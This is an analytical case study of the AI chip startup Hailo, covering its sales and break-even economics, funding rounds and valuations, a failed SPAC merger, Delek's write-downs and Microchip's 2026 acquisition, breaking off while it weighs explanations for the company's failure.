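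The assumed fixed cost may be too high. Hailo raised about $340 million in a little over nine years, or $36 million a year on average, although it must have spent less in its early years and more later. The table shows how many chips it would have had to sell each year under other assumptions.

| Yearly fixed cost | Margin of $10 | Margin of $20 | Margin of $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 3 million | 1.5 million | 750,000 |
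| $60 million | 6 million | 3 million | 1.5 million |

Even the most favorable case in the table requires sales of 750,000 chips a year. If Hailo had sold 500,000 a year, it would have needed a margin of $60 per chip to cover $30 million a year, or $120 to cover $60 million. Security camera makers seem unlikely to pay prices that would allow such margins. When the Hailo-15 came out, Joshi described intense price pressure in their market and expected only a small share of cameras to use AI at all.

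Hailo raised $340 million and sold 500,000 processors, which is $680 of capital for each one sold. This ratio shows how few processors Hailo sold relative to the investment, not what each one cost to make or how much Hailo lost on it. Hailo would have had to pay for its designs and compiler even if it had sold nothing, and with ten times the sales, the ratio would have been $68. At a margin of $20 per processor, Hailo would have had to sell 17 million to earn back what investors had put in, before paying for anything else.

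The number of processors is a little uncertain. Schwiger and CTech's *Former unicorn Hailo cuts 50% of workforce amid funding pressure* both report it for Hailo's accelerators, so it may leave out the Hailo-15. Hailo may also have counted chips still in distributors' warehouses. Neither is likely to make much difference, unless the Hailo-15 sold far better than the products the company publicized.

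Hailo could also try to lower the number of chips it needed to sell. When it laid off about 110 of its 220 employees in June 2026, it said that partners and resellers could take over much of the customer support. Using resellers this way reduces the fixed cost, but they keep part of the price. If the layoffs had cut the fixed cost in the example from $60 million to $30 million and resellers had reduced the margin per chip from $20 to $15, Hailo would still have needed to sell 2 million chips a year.

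### Foundry prices and the data-center boom

The cost per unit depends largely on what the foundry charges. Globes attributed the rise in Taiwanese foundry prices to demand for AI processors but gave no figures, so it is impossible to say how much more Hailo paid in 2025 or 2026.

The explanation is plausible. A foundry can process a limited number of wafers a month and needs years to build a new factory. If the makers of data-center chips want more wafers than it can produce, it can raise its prices. The largest foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, made a net profit of about 45% of its revenue in 2025, so it was under little pressure to offer discounts.

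Hailo could hardly have negotiated for one. If each of its chips measured 10 by 10 millimeters and a fifth of them were defective, a wafer would yield about 510 good chips, and all 500,000 processors would have required about 1,000 wafers. TSMC produced some 15 million wafers in 2025, or about 1,000 every 35 minutes.

Small companies can have trouble getting a foundry's attention. Leading foundries are difficult to approach without the prospect of "massive volumes", according to imec's *ASIC development*, a page advertising its help with this problem. Hailo used intermediaries, imec and later Avnet ASIC. Avnet ASIC had completed two chip designs with Hailo before Hailo chose it for the next generation, according to Flaherty in *Hailo taps Avnet ASIC for AI chips*. It provided access to TSMC and managed production, so Hailo did not have to deal with the foundry directly. Such a service saves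 a small company from hiring its own specialists, but the intermediary charges for it.

Foundry prices may not have hurt Hailo very much. Data-center processors mostly use the newest manufacturing processes, while a chip for cheap cameras can use an older one, where there may be less competition for capacity. The effect on the break-even point would also have been modest. If each chip in the example had cost $2 more, the margin would have fallen to $18 and Hailo would have needed to sell 3.3 million chips a year instead of 3 million. Higher prices made Hailo's position worse, but its sales were so far below break-even that eliminating the cost of the chips entirely might not have saved the company.

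### Customers and developers

Hailo claimed more than 100 customers in 2021 and more than 300 by the time Raspberry Pi chose the Hailo-8L for its AI Kit. In 2026, however, Microchip gave the figure as more than 100.

Different ways of counting are a more likely explanation for the lower customer figure than Hailo losing two thirds of its customers. Microchip referred to "current" customers, while Hailo's 300 may have included every company that had ever bought its chips. A camera maker that ordered ten samples, tested them and chose a rival's chip would then appear only in Hailo's count. The dozens of customers that Globes (2026) counted may be the companies that ordered regularly.

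Joshi listed NEC, Bosch and Konica Minolta among the customers Hailo had announced by 2023. These are impressive names, but a large company can run many trials at once, and a trial costs it very little compared with a new product line. NEC was also an investor, so it had an extra reason to try the chips.

Serving so many potential customers was expensive. Most of them were in East Asia, far from Hailo's engineers in Tel Aviv. At one point the company had offices in Tokyo, Taipei, Shenzhen, Seoul, Munich, Silicon Valley and Chicago, according to Techtime, as well as distributors on several continents. A trial that led to no order could take up as much of a support engineer's time as one that led to a large order.

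The developer community was even further from ordering in volume. Many of its 10,000 members were working on hobby projects that need only one accelerator. If each member had bought one board, they would have accounted for 2% of the processors Hailo had sold and about 0.33% of the 3 million a year in the example.

Hailo and Microchip hoped that developers would lead them to bigger customers. The sale announcement described the developer community as part of a "self-sustaining funnel" that turned interest into potential orders. An engineer who has used a Hailo chip with a Raspberry Pi to recognize birds at a feeder may suggest the same chip for a product at work. The employer then has to run its own trial, design a board and bring the product to market, which can take years. The community may be worth more to Microchip than it was to Hailo, because Microchip already sells other parts to many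 such employers.

### Revenue

Hailo did not publish its revenue. As a rough estimate, the 500,000 processors it sold would have brought in $25 million over about seven years at an assumed average price of $50. At $100, they would have brought in $50 million, still less than the assumed fixed cost for a single year. Sales of the Hailo-15 and payments for engineering work could have added to this revenue.

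*Hailo*, an entry in a startup database run by Spain's national entrepreneurship office, Oficina Nacional de Emprendimiento, gives much higher, unexplained revenue estimates of $41.0 million for 2021 and $49.8 million for 2022. These are hard to believe because they total $90.8 million, or about $182 for each of the 500,000 processors, even if Hailo had sold all of them in those two years. The 2021 estimate also conflicts with Danon's statement in October 2021 that significant income was still to come.

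## How Hailo raised its money and ran out of it

Hailo's sales never came close to covering its costs, so it depended on investors. By April 2024 they had put in about $340 million, three quarters of it in two rounds that valued the company at more than $1 billion.

| Date | Sum raised | Reported valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to May 2019 | $26.5 million | Not published | Zohar Zisapel, Maniv Mobility, OurCrowd, Gil Agmon, Delek |
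| March 2020 | $60 million | Not published | NEC, ABB and earlier investors |
| October 2021 | $136 million | $1.13 billion | Poalim Equity, Gil Agmon, Israeli car importers |
| April 2024 | $120 million | $1.2 billion | The Zisapel family, Alfred Akirov, Gil Agmon |

The four sums add up to $342.5 million, which is consistent with the $340 million that Globes reported in June 2026. The summary of Globes' Hebrew article of 15 July gives about $350 million. The higher figure may include the loan of at least $9 million that Hailo took in January 2026, or it may be a loose rounding.

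Much of the money came from the Israeli car trade. An early round led by the transport fund Maniv Mobility included Zisapel and Gil Agmon, according to OurCrowd, an investment platform that also took part. Agmon runs Delek Automotive, which imports Mazda, Ford and BMW cars to Israel and made the largest investment in Hailo. Both Agmon and Delek had profited from similar investments before. *The entrepreneur with an eye for autotech unicorns* (Sternlicht, 2021) reports that Agmon put $14.7 million into Mobileye, an Israeli company whose chips interpret camera images for driver-assistance systems. Delek sold $158 million of Mobileye shares in 2016.

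Hailo must have looked like a chance to repeat this. After Delek invested, other car importers followed, including those of Kia and Suzuki, and some of the industry's executives put in their own money, according to Globes. But importers sell finished cars and have no say in which chips Kia or Suzuki builds into them, so they could give Hailo money but not design wins. NEC and the Swiss robot maker ABB were better placed to use the chips themselves.

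Globes' *US chipmaker in advanced talks to buy Hailo* adds the billionaire Idan Ofer and the bank-backed fund Poalim Equity to the list of investors. Mooly Eden, a former Intel executive, sat on Hailo's board, and Eyal Waldman, who founded the networking-chip company Mellanox, advised it. But most of the investors did not usually finance chip companies, and Hailo needed them to keep putting in money for years.

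### What the $1.2 billion measured

In Hailo's April 2024 round, the new shares made up roughly a tenth of the company, and the valuation applied their price to all the shares. For example, if a company with 90 million shares sells 10 million new ones at $12 each, it receives $120 million. Its valuation is $12 times all 100 million shares, or $1.2 billion, although nobody has offered anything for the other 90 million.

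The $120 million went to Hailo, which needed it for salaries and chip development. Shareholders could turn their part of the $1.2 billion into cash only by finding buyers for their shares, and anyone trying to sell a large stake at once would probably have had to accept a lower price.

The new shares may also have been worth more than the old ones. Investors in a private company usually get preferred shares, and part of the price pays for rights such as an early claim on the money from a sale. Ordinary shares lack those rights, so valuing them at the same price makes the company look more valuable than it is.

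The 2024 valuation is also less reliable because insiders helped to set it. CTech's *Cash-strapped AI chip startup Hailo sees valuation halved to under $500 million* (2026) names the Zisapel family, the property investor Alfred Akirov and Agmon as leading investors in the round. The Zisapels and Agmon had backed Hailo from its early years, so the new price also determined the paper value of shares they already held. They were risking their money, so the price was some evidence of Hailo's value, but a bid from a new investor would have been better evidence.

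The valuation also rose less than it seemed to. In June 2021, while the earlier round was still open, Sternlicht reported that Hailo was raising $110 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion. By October the company had raised $26 million more, and the reported valuation was $30 million higher. These increases are almost equal, which suggests that the valuation included the new money and the share price had not changed.

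Hailo's share price probably stayed flat or fell slightly over the two and a half years between the 2021 and 2024 deals, even though the company launched the Hailo-15 in that time. Selling another $120 million of shares at the 2021 price would have raised its valuation from $1.13 billion to $1.25 billion, but the reported figure was $1.2 billion. CTech calls the 2024 deal an extension of the 2021 round, and companies often sell shares in an extension on much the same terms as before.

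Press reports give two different peaks for Hailo's value. The $1.1 billion in the Hebrew article fits the 2021 round, and the $1.2 billion in other reports comes from 2024. The difference is smaller than the cash investors added between those years.

### How long the money lasted

Hailo raised a total of $256 million in October 2021 and April 2024, but by January 2026 it needed an emergency loan. If it had about as much cash then as just before the 2021 round, it had spent about $256 million more than it earned over those 51 months, or about $5 million a month.

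That is $60 million a year, the higher of the two fixed-cost figures in the break-even table. Hailo's fixed costs were probably even higher, because its sales must have covered part of them. The table's lower figure, $30 million, therefore looks unrealistically low for these years.

If Hailo spent $5 million a month, the $136 million it raised in 2021 would have lasted 27 months and the $120 million it raised in 2024 another 24. At that rate it had to raise well over $100 million roughly every two years, and it would have needed the next round by early 2026. Investors would then have had to decide whether to put more money into a company whose share price had not risen since 2021.

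### January 2026: a small layoff and an expensive loan

On 8 January 2026 Globes reported that Hailo was laying off about 10% of its 300 employees. The company said it was cutting investment in fields that were slower to adopt AI and expanding into robotics and other physical AI, meaning AI in machines that act in the world. Industry sources told the newspaper that the layoffs did not reflect a significant slowdown in business.

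Hailo also said the change had nothing to do with funding rounds, yet in the same article it said it expected to raise "significant capital" as part of the move. The layoffs could not have saved much. If an employee cost $150,000 a year, a plausible figure for an Israeli chip company, 30 fewer employees would have saved $4.5 million a year, less than one month's spending.

Delek lent Hailo $9 million that month at 1.5% interest a month, according to CTech, which cites Delek's accounts. The rate could rise to 3% a month if no "liquidity event" took place within a year. A liquidity event is a deal, such as a sale or a stock-market listing, that lets investors turn their shares into cash or into shares they can trade.

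Monthly rates look lower than they are. If Hailo did not pay the interest as it fell due, each month's interest would be added to the debt and would earn interest itself:

1.015¹² ≈ 1.196, or 19.6% a year

1.03¹² ≈ 1.426, or 42.6% a year

Hailo would have owed about $10.8 million after one year and $15.3 million after a second year at the higher rate. If the contract did not allow compound interest, the yearly rates would have been 18% and 36%.

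These are rates for a borrower that may not repay. If a safe loan pays 4% a year, a lender charging 19.6% would earn the same on average if about one borrower in eight paid nothing back. Given how little cash Hailo had, that rate was not excessive for the risk. Delek had another reason to lend. It valued its stake in Hailo at about $55 million, and the stake would probably have become worthless if Hailo had run out of cash.

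The loan's small size was a bigger problem for Hailo than the interest. The company was spending about $5 million a month more than it earned, so the loan covered less than two months of the shortfall. Interest at the lower rate came to less than $2 million in the first year. Hailo kept going until the summer, so it must have had other cash in January or received money that the press did not report.

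Sources differ on the size of the loan. Delek's accounts give $9 million, which is the best figure for Delek's own share. In June Globes reported a $12 million loan from "interested parties", a term that Israeli securities law uses for large shareholders and directors, among others. The Hebrew article of 15 July gives "up to" $12 million and names only Delek as the lender. Perhaps Delek lent $9 million and other shareholders lent the rest, or perhaps Hailo could borrow up to $12 million and had taken only $9 million.

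### The plan to merge with a SPAC

A SPAC, a type of shell company, offered Hailo a way to raise money from new investors. A SPAC's founders sell shares to the public, usually for $10 each, and put the money in a trust account. They then have a limited time, often about two years, to find a private company that wants to merge.

In the merger, the private company's owners exchange their shares for shares in the listed company, and the money in the trust goes to the combined business. SiliconANGLE notes that this is faster than an ordinary listing and spares the company a roadshow, a series of meetings to win over large investors. Speed mattered to Hailo because it was running out of cash.

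A SPAC merger can raise much less than the SPAC holds, because before the merger each shareholder can ask for about $10 a share back from the trust, plus interest. If Hailo had merged with a SPAC that held $100 million and all the shareholders had stayed, the money would have covered 20 months at $5 million a month. If holders of 90% of the shares had asked for their money back, which has been common since 2022, only $10 million would have remained, enough for two months before lawyers' and bankers' fees.

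To guard against this, a SPAC can look for other investors who promise to buy shares when the merger closes. These investors study the business much as ordinary investors would, and they are hard to win over when the company's own backers will only lend to it at 1.5% a month. Getting cash quickly from the merger therefore depended on persuading the same sort of investors Hailo had failed to persuade before.

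Such a merger can also fail if the private company lacks accounts that meet US rules, the SPAC reaches its deadline, or either side decides that the agreed price is wrong. Hailo had signed only a memorandum of understanding, which CTech describes as non-binding, so either side could still withdraw.

A failed merger is often less serious for the SPAC than for its partner. The SPAC Israel Acquisitions Corp. announced a merger with the drone company Gadfin six months after losing a planned one with Pomvom, according to Globes' *Izhar Shay's SPAC finds new acquisition target*. Hailo could hardly afford a six-month search for another partner.

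Hailo almost certainly signed the memorandum in March. CTech's article of 3 April gives that month and cites accounts that Delek published on 31 March. Globes dates the memorandum to April, when the plan became widely known.

### June 2026: the plan fails

On 8 June Hailo announced that it was laying off about 110 of its 220 employees, and Delek disclosed that the SPAC merger had fallen through. According to Globes, Hailo had said that it was not making progress with the merger and had no plans for another. Hailo gave no reason, and the press did not name the SPAC. There is no evidence that the plan got far enough for the SPAC's shareholders to withdraw money from its trust, though heavy withdrawals are a common cause of such failures.

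Hailo had about 300 employees at the start of January, and the first layoffs should have left about 270. By June it had 220, so about 50 more people had left without a public announcement. Some may have resigned because they could see that the company was in trouble.

Hailo gave much the same reason for the second layoffs as it had in January, when it cut 30 jobs. It wanted to concentrate on robots and drones and leave markets where customers were adopting AI more slowly than expected. Danon told CTech that he expected tens of millions of connected devices, drones and robots with AI in the coming years. The strategy was the same in June as in January, but Hailo would no longer get the money from the merger.

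If each employee cost $150,000 a year, the June layoffs would have saved about $1.4 million a month. If Hailo had been losing $5 million a month with 300 employees, it would still have been losing about $4 million with 220 and $2.6 million with 110. The layoffs gave Hailo more time but could not make it profitable, and the savings would have taken a while to arrive because employees are entitled to notice.

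The company said that a leaner organization would give potential investors or buyers more flexibility. A buyer with its own sales and support staff would not need to pay for Hailo's. But the layoffs could also have made Hailo less valuable to a buyer if its best engineers had left, since much of a chip company's value lies in the engineers who know its designs and compiler.

### Hailo in Delek's accounts

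Delek, which owns 12.1% of Hailo, has to publish its accounts because it is listed on the Tel Aviv stock exchange. Those accounts are the best public record of how Hailo's value collapsed. The table shows the value in millions of shekels (NIS).

| Date | Value in Delek's accounts | Change | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 412 | | |
| End of 2025 | 170 | −242 | Lower value based on SPAC offers |
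| End of March 2026 | 197 | +27 | Loan to Hailo |
| After the write-down in the second quarter | About 36 | −161 | Failed merger and cheap sale |

Even the first figure, from only eight months after the round, is lower than Hailo's valuation would suggest. NIS 412 million was about $113 million at the exchange rate of the time, whereas 12.1% of $1.2 billion is $145 million. The difference may be because Delek held a slightly smaller stake then, or because it owned mainly older shares with weaker rights than those Hailo sold in 2024.

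Delek based its estimate for the end of 2025 on offers that Hailo had received from several SPACs. It then cut the value by about 26% because the merger would take time and Delek would probably have to wait afterwards before it could sell its shares. This lock-up period commonly lasts about six months and exposes the owner to any fall in the share price.

Delek had experience with SPAC mergers through Innoviz, an Israeli maker of laser sensors for cars. It had invested $12 million in the company, which merged with a SPAC in 2021 at a valuation of $1.4 billion. In June of that year Delek's stake was worth $63 million, according to Sternlicht. By the end of 2024 Innoviz's shares had lost most of their value.

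CTech converted the NIS 170 million into $55 million. Dividing this by Delek's share of the company gives a value for all of Hailo:

$55 million ÷ 0.121 ≈ $455 million

This agrees with the "less than $500 million" that CTech reported. It also suggests that the figure already included the 26% cut, since without the cut it would have been about $615 million ($455 million ÷ 0.74). Reports that the merger valued Hailo at less than $500 million may therefore have been based on Delek's cautious estimate rather than the price the SPACs had offered.

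The division is only a rough check, because it treats all of Hailo's shares as equal. They were probably close to equal under the SPAC plan, since preferred shares usually turn into ordinary ones when a company goes public. In a sale at a low price, some shareholders are paid before others, so a 12.1% stake can bring in much more or much less than 12.1% of the price. Delek's percentage also depends on whether employees' stock options count as shares.

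The offers were also weak evidence of Hailo's value. A SPAC pays mostly with new shares in the combined company, so it can offer a high price while spending little cash. Its founders usually receive about a fifth of its shares for almost nothing, but those shares become worthless if the SPAC doesn't complete a merger in time, so the founders may prefer an overpriced merger to none. Delek's 26% cut allowed for delay and the lock-up, but apparently not for the chance that the merger would never happen.

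The weaker dollar accounted for roughly a fifth of Delek's NIS 242 million write-down in 2025. The dollar fell from about NIS 3.65 to NIS 3.19 that year, so a stake with an unchanged dollar value would have lost about NIS 50 million in Delek's accounts.

The increase to NIS 197 million in March 2026 probably came from Delek adding its January loan to the value of its shares, so it did not mean that Hailo was recovering. Delek made the loan after the date of the annual accounts. At the exchange rate that CTech used, $9 million was about NIS 28 million, almost exactly the size of the increase. A loan of $12 million would have added about NIS 37 million, so the increase also supports the lower figure for Delek's part of the lending.

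On 8 June, after the merger had failed, Delek said it would write off most of the NIS 197 million. Globes reported in August that the final write-down was about NIS 161 million, while CTech put it at $54 million. By August, Hailo had agreed to a sale for the low tens of millions of dollars.

That left about NIS 36 million, or $12 million. With interest at 1.5% a month, the $9 million loan would have grown to about $9.8 million, or NIS 29 million, by the end of June. If Delek expected full repayment, only about NIS 7 million remained for its shares in Hailo, about 96% less than the NIS 170 million of six months earlier.

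Delek lost about NIS 88 million in the quarter, which would have been profitable without the write-down. The number of new cars it sold in the first half of the year had also fallen by about 42%.

Delek lost much less cash than it wrote off. By June 2021 it had invested $34.5 million in Hailo and owned about 12%. To keep that share after the 2024 round, it would have had to invest about $15 million more, so its total investment, apart from the loan, was probably around $50 million. Delek valued its shares at $113 million in its accounts at the end of 2024, so more than half of what it later wrote off was paper profit.

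## The sale: what was sold, who was paid and how it ended

A company that spends cash as quickly as Hailo eventually has to raise more, find a buyer or become insolvent, one of Globes' sources said. By July 2026 Hailo's attempt to raise money through a SPAC had just failed, so it was trying to sell while it could still pay its employees. How much of the company the sale would save depended on what the buyer was willing to take over.

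### A whole company or only its designs

Hailo wanted to sell its whole operation. The simplest way is for the buyer to purchase all the shares, so that the company keeps its debts, contracts and employees under a new owner. Most customers would notice little at first, although some contracts allow the other side to withdraw when a company changes hands. A buyer can also take over the products, contracts and staff without buying the company, but then it usually needs the consent of each customer and supplier.

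In the smaller deal that the parties were considering, the buyer would have acquired Hailo's intellectual property, including its patents, chip layouts and compiler source code, and offered jobs to the engineers it wanted. Hailo would have kept its debts, office leases, unsold chips and customer contracts. It would have used the proceeds to pay its creditors, dismissed the remaining staff and closed.

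That would have hurt a camera maker that had built its product around the Hailo-15. If the camera was due to sell 50,000 units a year for another four years, its maker would have had to find 200,000 chips before the supply ended or redesign the camera around a competitor's chip. The maker would also have lost support for the compiler. Cameras already in use would have kept working, but the last version of the compiler might not have been able to handle some operations in a newer neural network.

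The designs alone might not have been enough to restart production either. Hailo's chips contain circuits licensed from Arm, Arteris IP and Cadence, and such licenses usually can't pass to another company without the licensor's permission. A large chipmaker may have its own agreements with these suppliers, but it would still have had to check every part of the chip.

Even so, a buyer had good reason to consider the smaller deal. With 110 employees, Hailo was probably still losing around $2.6 million a month, or $31 million a year, so running the whole company for a year could have cost about as much as buying it. A buyer that only wanted better accelerators in its own chips could have avoided most of that expense, along with any unknown claims from Hailo's past.

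### Who gets paid first

Lenders get their money before shareholders do. If a lender has a claim on particular assets, such as patents, it can normally collect from the sale of those assets before other creditors. It is not public whether Delek, which made the emergency loan in January, had such a claim.

The company also has to pay the lawyers and bankers who arranged the sale, as well as wages, notice pay and unused vacation. In a court-supervised insolvency, the law sets the order of payment and gives employees priority for part of their unpaid wages. In a negotiated sale, the contract can leave some of these obligations with the company after it changes hands, and the buyer will usually offer a lower price to account for them.

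Whatever remains goes to the shareholders. Holders of preferred shares usually have a liquidation preference, the right to receive a set sum, often the amount they invested, before ordinary shareholders get anything. Founders and employees mostly have ordinary shares or options to buy them, so they are paid last.

Hailo's actual terms are not public, but an example with assumed figures shows how this works. Suppose the company owed $12 million in loans, costs and staff claims came to $8 million, and all the $340 million it had raised carried an equal preference. A price of $50 million would leave the investors $30 million, or about 9 cents for each dollar they had put in, and a price of $20 million would leave them nothing.

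| Assumed price | Left for investors | Recovered per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $30 million | $10 million | 3 cents |
| $50 million | $30 million | 9 cents |
| $90 million | $70 million | 21 cents |

Investors often also negotiate which of them gets paid first. If those who put in $120 million in 2024 had that right, they would take the whole $30 million in the $50 million case and recover 25 cents per dollar. Everyone who had invested only in earlier rounds would get nothing.

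Ordinary shareholders would receive money only if the price exceeded $360 million. The founders and engineers would therefore have gained nothing from their shares by helping to raise the price from $30 million to $50 million, although a buyer would have little interest in the company without them. To give key employees a reason to help, sellers commonly set aside part of the price for them, often around a tenth. At a price of $50 million, that would cost the investors $5 million and reduce their recovery to about 7 cents per dollar. The buyer can also pay bonuses to people who stay. Hailo and its buyer have not said whether they did either.

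Delek was both a lender and a shareholder, which gave it a particular reason to accept a quick sale. In the example, its loan would be safe at a sale price of $20 million. Each additional $10 million would bring Delek only about $1.5 million for its shares, assuming it had invested $50 million of the $340 million. Holding out for a better offer could have put the loan at risk for a small gain.

Delek's accounts also allow an estimate of the price. After its write-down, Delek seems to have valued its Hailo shares at about NIS 7 million ($2.3 million), or nearly 5 cents per dollar invested. If all investors expected to recover the same proportion, they would share about $16 million. Adding the assumed $20 million for loans and costs gives a price of $36 million. This estimate is very rough, because an error of NIS 5 million in the value of Delek's shares would change it to about $25 million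 or $47 million.

### Microchip's purchase

Microchip signed the agreement on 24 July, subject to regulatory approvals and other customary conditions, and completed the purchase on 21 September, as planned. The announcements describe Microchip as buying Hailo as a company, with its products, software and customers. They do not specify whether Microchip bought shares or assets, so it is unclear who took on Hailo's remaining debts.

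According to both announcements, the terms were not disclosed and Microchip expected no material impact on its financial results. Under US securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. There is no fixed threshold, but accountants often start with 5% of pre-tax profit and then consider whether other factors make a smaller sum important.

Hailo was far too small to reach that level. Microchip had sales of $4.713 billion in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, and its business then improved. It made a net profit of $373.6 million in the September quarter. If Hailo kept losing $2.6 million a month, that would reduce a quarterly profit of this size by about 2%.

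The statement gives little indication of the price, however. A buyer records what it acquires as assets and spreads the cost of some of them over several years, rather than deducting the whole price from its profit at once. Microchip could have paid $200 million, about 4% of its yearly sales, and perhaps still expected no material effect on its results.

Microchip's cash flow narrows the range. In his prepared remarks on the November earnings call, chief financial officer Eric Bjornholt did not give a price, but said that net debt had fallen by $31.7 million during the quarter even after the company had paid for Hailo. Benzinga's *Microchip Technology Q2 2027 Earnings Call Transcript* also gives the quarter's adjusted free cash flow, the money left after running the business and investing in equipment, as $377.1 million. Dividends on some 540 million ordinary shares would have taken about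 $246 million of this:

$377 million − $246 million − $32 million ≈ $99 million

Microchip therefore had about $99 million left for Hailo and everything else, including dividends on preferred shares. It may have received other cash, such as money from employees buying shares, or agreed to pay part of the price later. Unless those sums were large, it probably paid less than $100 million for Hailo, which fits the "tens of millions" in the July report.

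Microchip's balance sheet also makes a very high price less likely. When a buyer pays more than the value of the assets it can identify, such as patents, customer relationships and unsold chips, it records the excess as goodwill. Microchip's goodwill at the end of September was about $6.7 billion, only 0.1%, or roughly $7 million, more than a year earlier, according to OpenCapital's *Microchip Technology MCHP Balance Sheet Statement*. However, Microchip may have assigned most of what it paid to Hailo's patents and designs rather than to goodwill.

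An exact price would most likely appear in the full quarterly report, which Microchip's *Financial Results* page lists alongside the earnings release. But US accounting rules do not require a company to give details of an immaterial acquisition.

Microchip has been more open about Hailo's sales. Its forecast of about $1.6 billion in sales for the December quarter includes about $4 million from Hailo, according to MarketBeat's *Microchip Technology Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*. That is about 0.25% of the total and less than the $6 million expected from Vorago, an aerospace and defense supplier that Microchip had also just bought.

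Four quarters like that would bring in $16 million. If each of the 110 employees cost $150,000 a year, their pay would total $16.5 million, which is more than Hailo's sales even before the cost of making the chips. A forecast for one quarter is a weak basis for a yearly figure, especially just after a change of owner, but it is better evidence of Hailo's sales than the estimates in startup databases. It also helps explain a low price, since at $30 million Microchip would have paid nearly two years' sales for a business that was probably still losing money.

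### The July report compared with the outcome

| Report of 15 July | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The buyer was a US chipmaker listed on Nasdaq | Microchip is based in Arizona and listed on Nasdaq |
| The parties would sign within two weeks | They signed within nine days and completed the sale after 68 |
| Hailo wanted to sell everything, but a smaller deal was possible | Microchip announced that it was buying the company |
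| The price was in the low tens of millions of dollars | Undisclosed, but probably less than $100 million |
| Shareholders would write off their investment | Delek wrote off most of its holding |

The report correctly described what Hailo wanted to sell but did not specify what the buyer would take, so it was consistent with either outcome.

The sources were right about the buyer and the timing, which makes the price they gave more believable. Someone who knew that a signing was days away was probably close enough to the talks to know roughly what the buyer was offering. The final price could still have differed, since the parties had not settled the scope of the deal when the newspaper published its report.

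Later articles may add little independent support for the Globes report. CTech's *Microchip acquires Hailo after Israeli AI chip startup's dramatic fall* cites industry estimates that the price was a fraction of Hailo's earlier valuations, but those estimates may come from the same people who spoke to Globes, or from readers of its report. The figures from Delek and Microchip are better evidence because both companies had to account for the sale in their books. Together with the Globes report, they make a price between $20 million and $50 million most likely, though it could have been somewhat higher.

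### What Microchip wanted and promised

Microchip's main products include microcontrollers, small processors that control devices such as motors and household appliances. It also sells field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a customer can rearrange after manufacture, and parts for power supply, communication and security. Hailo added to this range accelerators that were already on the market, a processor for cameras and the software to use them. In July, Microchip named drones, robots, smart cameras and industrial automation as the main uses.

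The company had already bought two smaller AI businesses. VectorBlox, acquired in 2019, made software for running neural networks on FPGAs. Neuronix, acquired in April 2024, made networks smaller so that they needed less computing. Peddie thinks Neuronix's methods could help Hailo, since a smaller network runs faster on almost any chip, but sees no obvious connection between Hailo and VectorBlox.

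Peddie's simpler explanation for the purchase is that Microchip lacked a proven accelerator, and many of Hailo's industrial and automotive customers probably already bought other parts from Microchip. The same salesperson could now offer a maker of warehouse cameras the accelerator, the power supply chip and the network connection. Hailo had needed its own offices and distributors to reach such customers, but Microchip already had both, so each additional Hailo chip could cost it less to sell.

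This explanation is more convincing than one based on quickly combining the two companies' technologies. A chip containing both a Microchip processor and a Hailo accelerator would first need full development and customer trials. Based on Microchip's earlier acquisitions, Peddie expects Hailo's chips to remain separate products. Microchip could then at least earn money from them while it decides whether a combined chip is worth the cost.

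When the sale closed, Microchip (2026) said it planned to keep supporting Hailo's existing chips, software and customer projects. It also promised Hailo's customers access to its worldwide sales and technical support staff, and said it would continue investing in software and new technology. It did not set a minimum period for the support or announce a successor to any of Hailo's chips. The release lists the support plan among its forward-looking statements, a legal label that warns investors that things may turn out differently.

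Microchip's habit of selling products for decades is therefore more reassuring than the promise itself. The Hailo-8 is already designed, so Microchip can keep ordering it as long as the foundry offers the manufacturing process and enough customers want the chip. The compiler is harder to keep useful, because engineers have to update it as new kinds of neural networks appear, even if a chip sells only a few thousand units a year.

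A larger owner does not guarantee quick deliveries either. In November, according to MarketBeat, Microchip's customers waited six to 32 weeks for orders, compared with four to eight weeks for most standard products in the past. Foundries, the companies that package and test its chips, and some of Microchip's own operations could not keep up. There is no separate figure for Hailo's products. A camera maker that chose a Hailo chip after the sale had less reason to fear that its supplier would disappear, but might still have had to wait months for the chips.

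### The employees and the effort to keep their skills in Israel

Hailo lost nearly two thirds of its jobs between the start of 2026 and Microchip's takeover. The sale of the whole company was the better of the two deals for the 110 people who remained, because a buyer interested mainly in the designs could have hired a few dozen engineers and left the others without work.

Industry sources told Globes in late July that most of the 110 would move to Microchip, which would set up a second development center in Israel, and that Danon would continue to lead Hailo. Danon was still chief executive when the sale closed. Microchip's announcements of the signing and the completion don't mention the center or the number of jobs, but they list the loss of key employees among the risks of the acquisition. That risk is real because engineers who can design AI accelerators are in demand around the world.

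In the months before the sale, Israel's Defense Ministry took part in efforts to keep Hailo's technology and skilled staff in the country, according to Globes' sources. The newspaper did not report whether the ministry offered money, looked for a buyer or considered placing orders. Hailo may have mattered to the ministry because a drone that can recognize objects without a data connection has military uses, but there is no public evidence that the ministry bought Hailo's chips or planned to.

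These efforts did not keep Hailo under Israeli ownership. They may have helped to keep its staff together, but nothing published so far connects the ministry to the terms of Microchip's purchase. If the second center opens with most of the engineers, their skills will stay in Israel for now, but Microchip will decide what they work on and own the results.

Microchip's existing center in Israel grew out of PowerDsine, a company whose chips send electrical power through network cables. The US chipmaker Microsemi bought PowerDsine in January 2007 for about $245 million, and Microchip acquired the center when it bought Microsemi in 2018. The English edition of Globes combines the two deals and dates the $245 million purchase of PowerDsine to 2018, while the Hebrew edition dates it to about twenty years ago.

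The Israeli center has lasted nearly two decades under American owners, even through a change of owner. That is an encouraging precedent for Hailo's staff, although PowerDsine's technology had found a large market by then. Hailo's expected sales were only $4 million a quarter when its engineers joined Microchip, so their center's future will probably depend more on whether Microchip wants to develop new accelerators in Israel.

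## Why Hailo failed: the explanations tested against other chip startups

Hailo was one of 181 AI processor makers that Peddie tracks. Together they have raised more than $30 billion in venture capital and grants. By September 2026, other companies had bought 25 of them and only two had shut down, so a sale is not unusual in this business. The low price is harder to explain. Insiders, analysts and the Israeli press have offered four reasons for it.

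### Four explanations

Almost everyone who spoke to Globes in July said Hailo's product was not the problem. Several blamed timing, because makers of cameras, robots and industrial machines had adopted AI more slowly than investors expected. "They built a product for a market that would eventually come," one source said. If timing was the cause, other edge AI companies should also have had little revenue in those years, even with good chips.

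The newspaper also blamed the data-center boom. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, most investment in chips went into processors for large language models, and by this account customers and investors turned away from edge AI. If so, edge AI startups should have struggled to raise money while makers of data-center chips found it easier.

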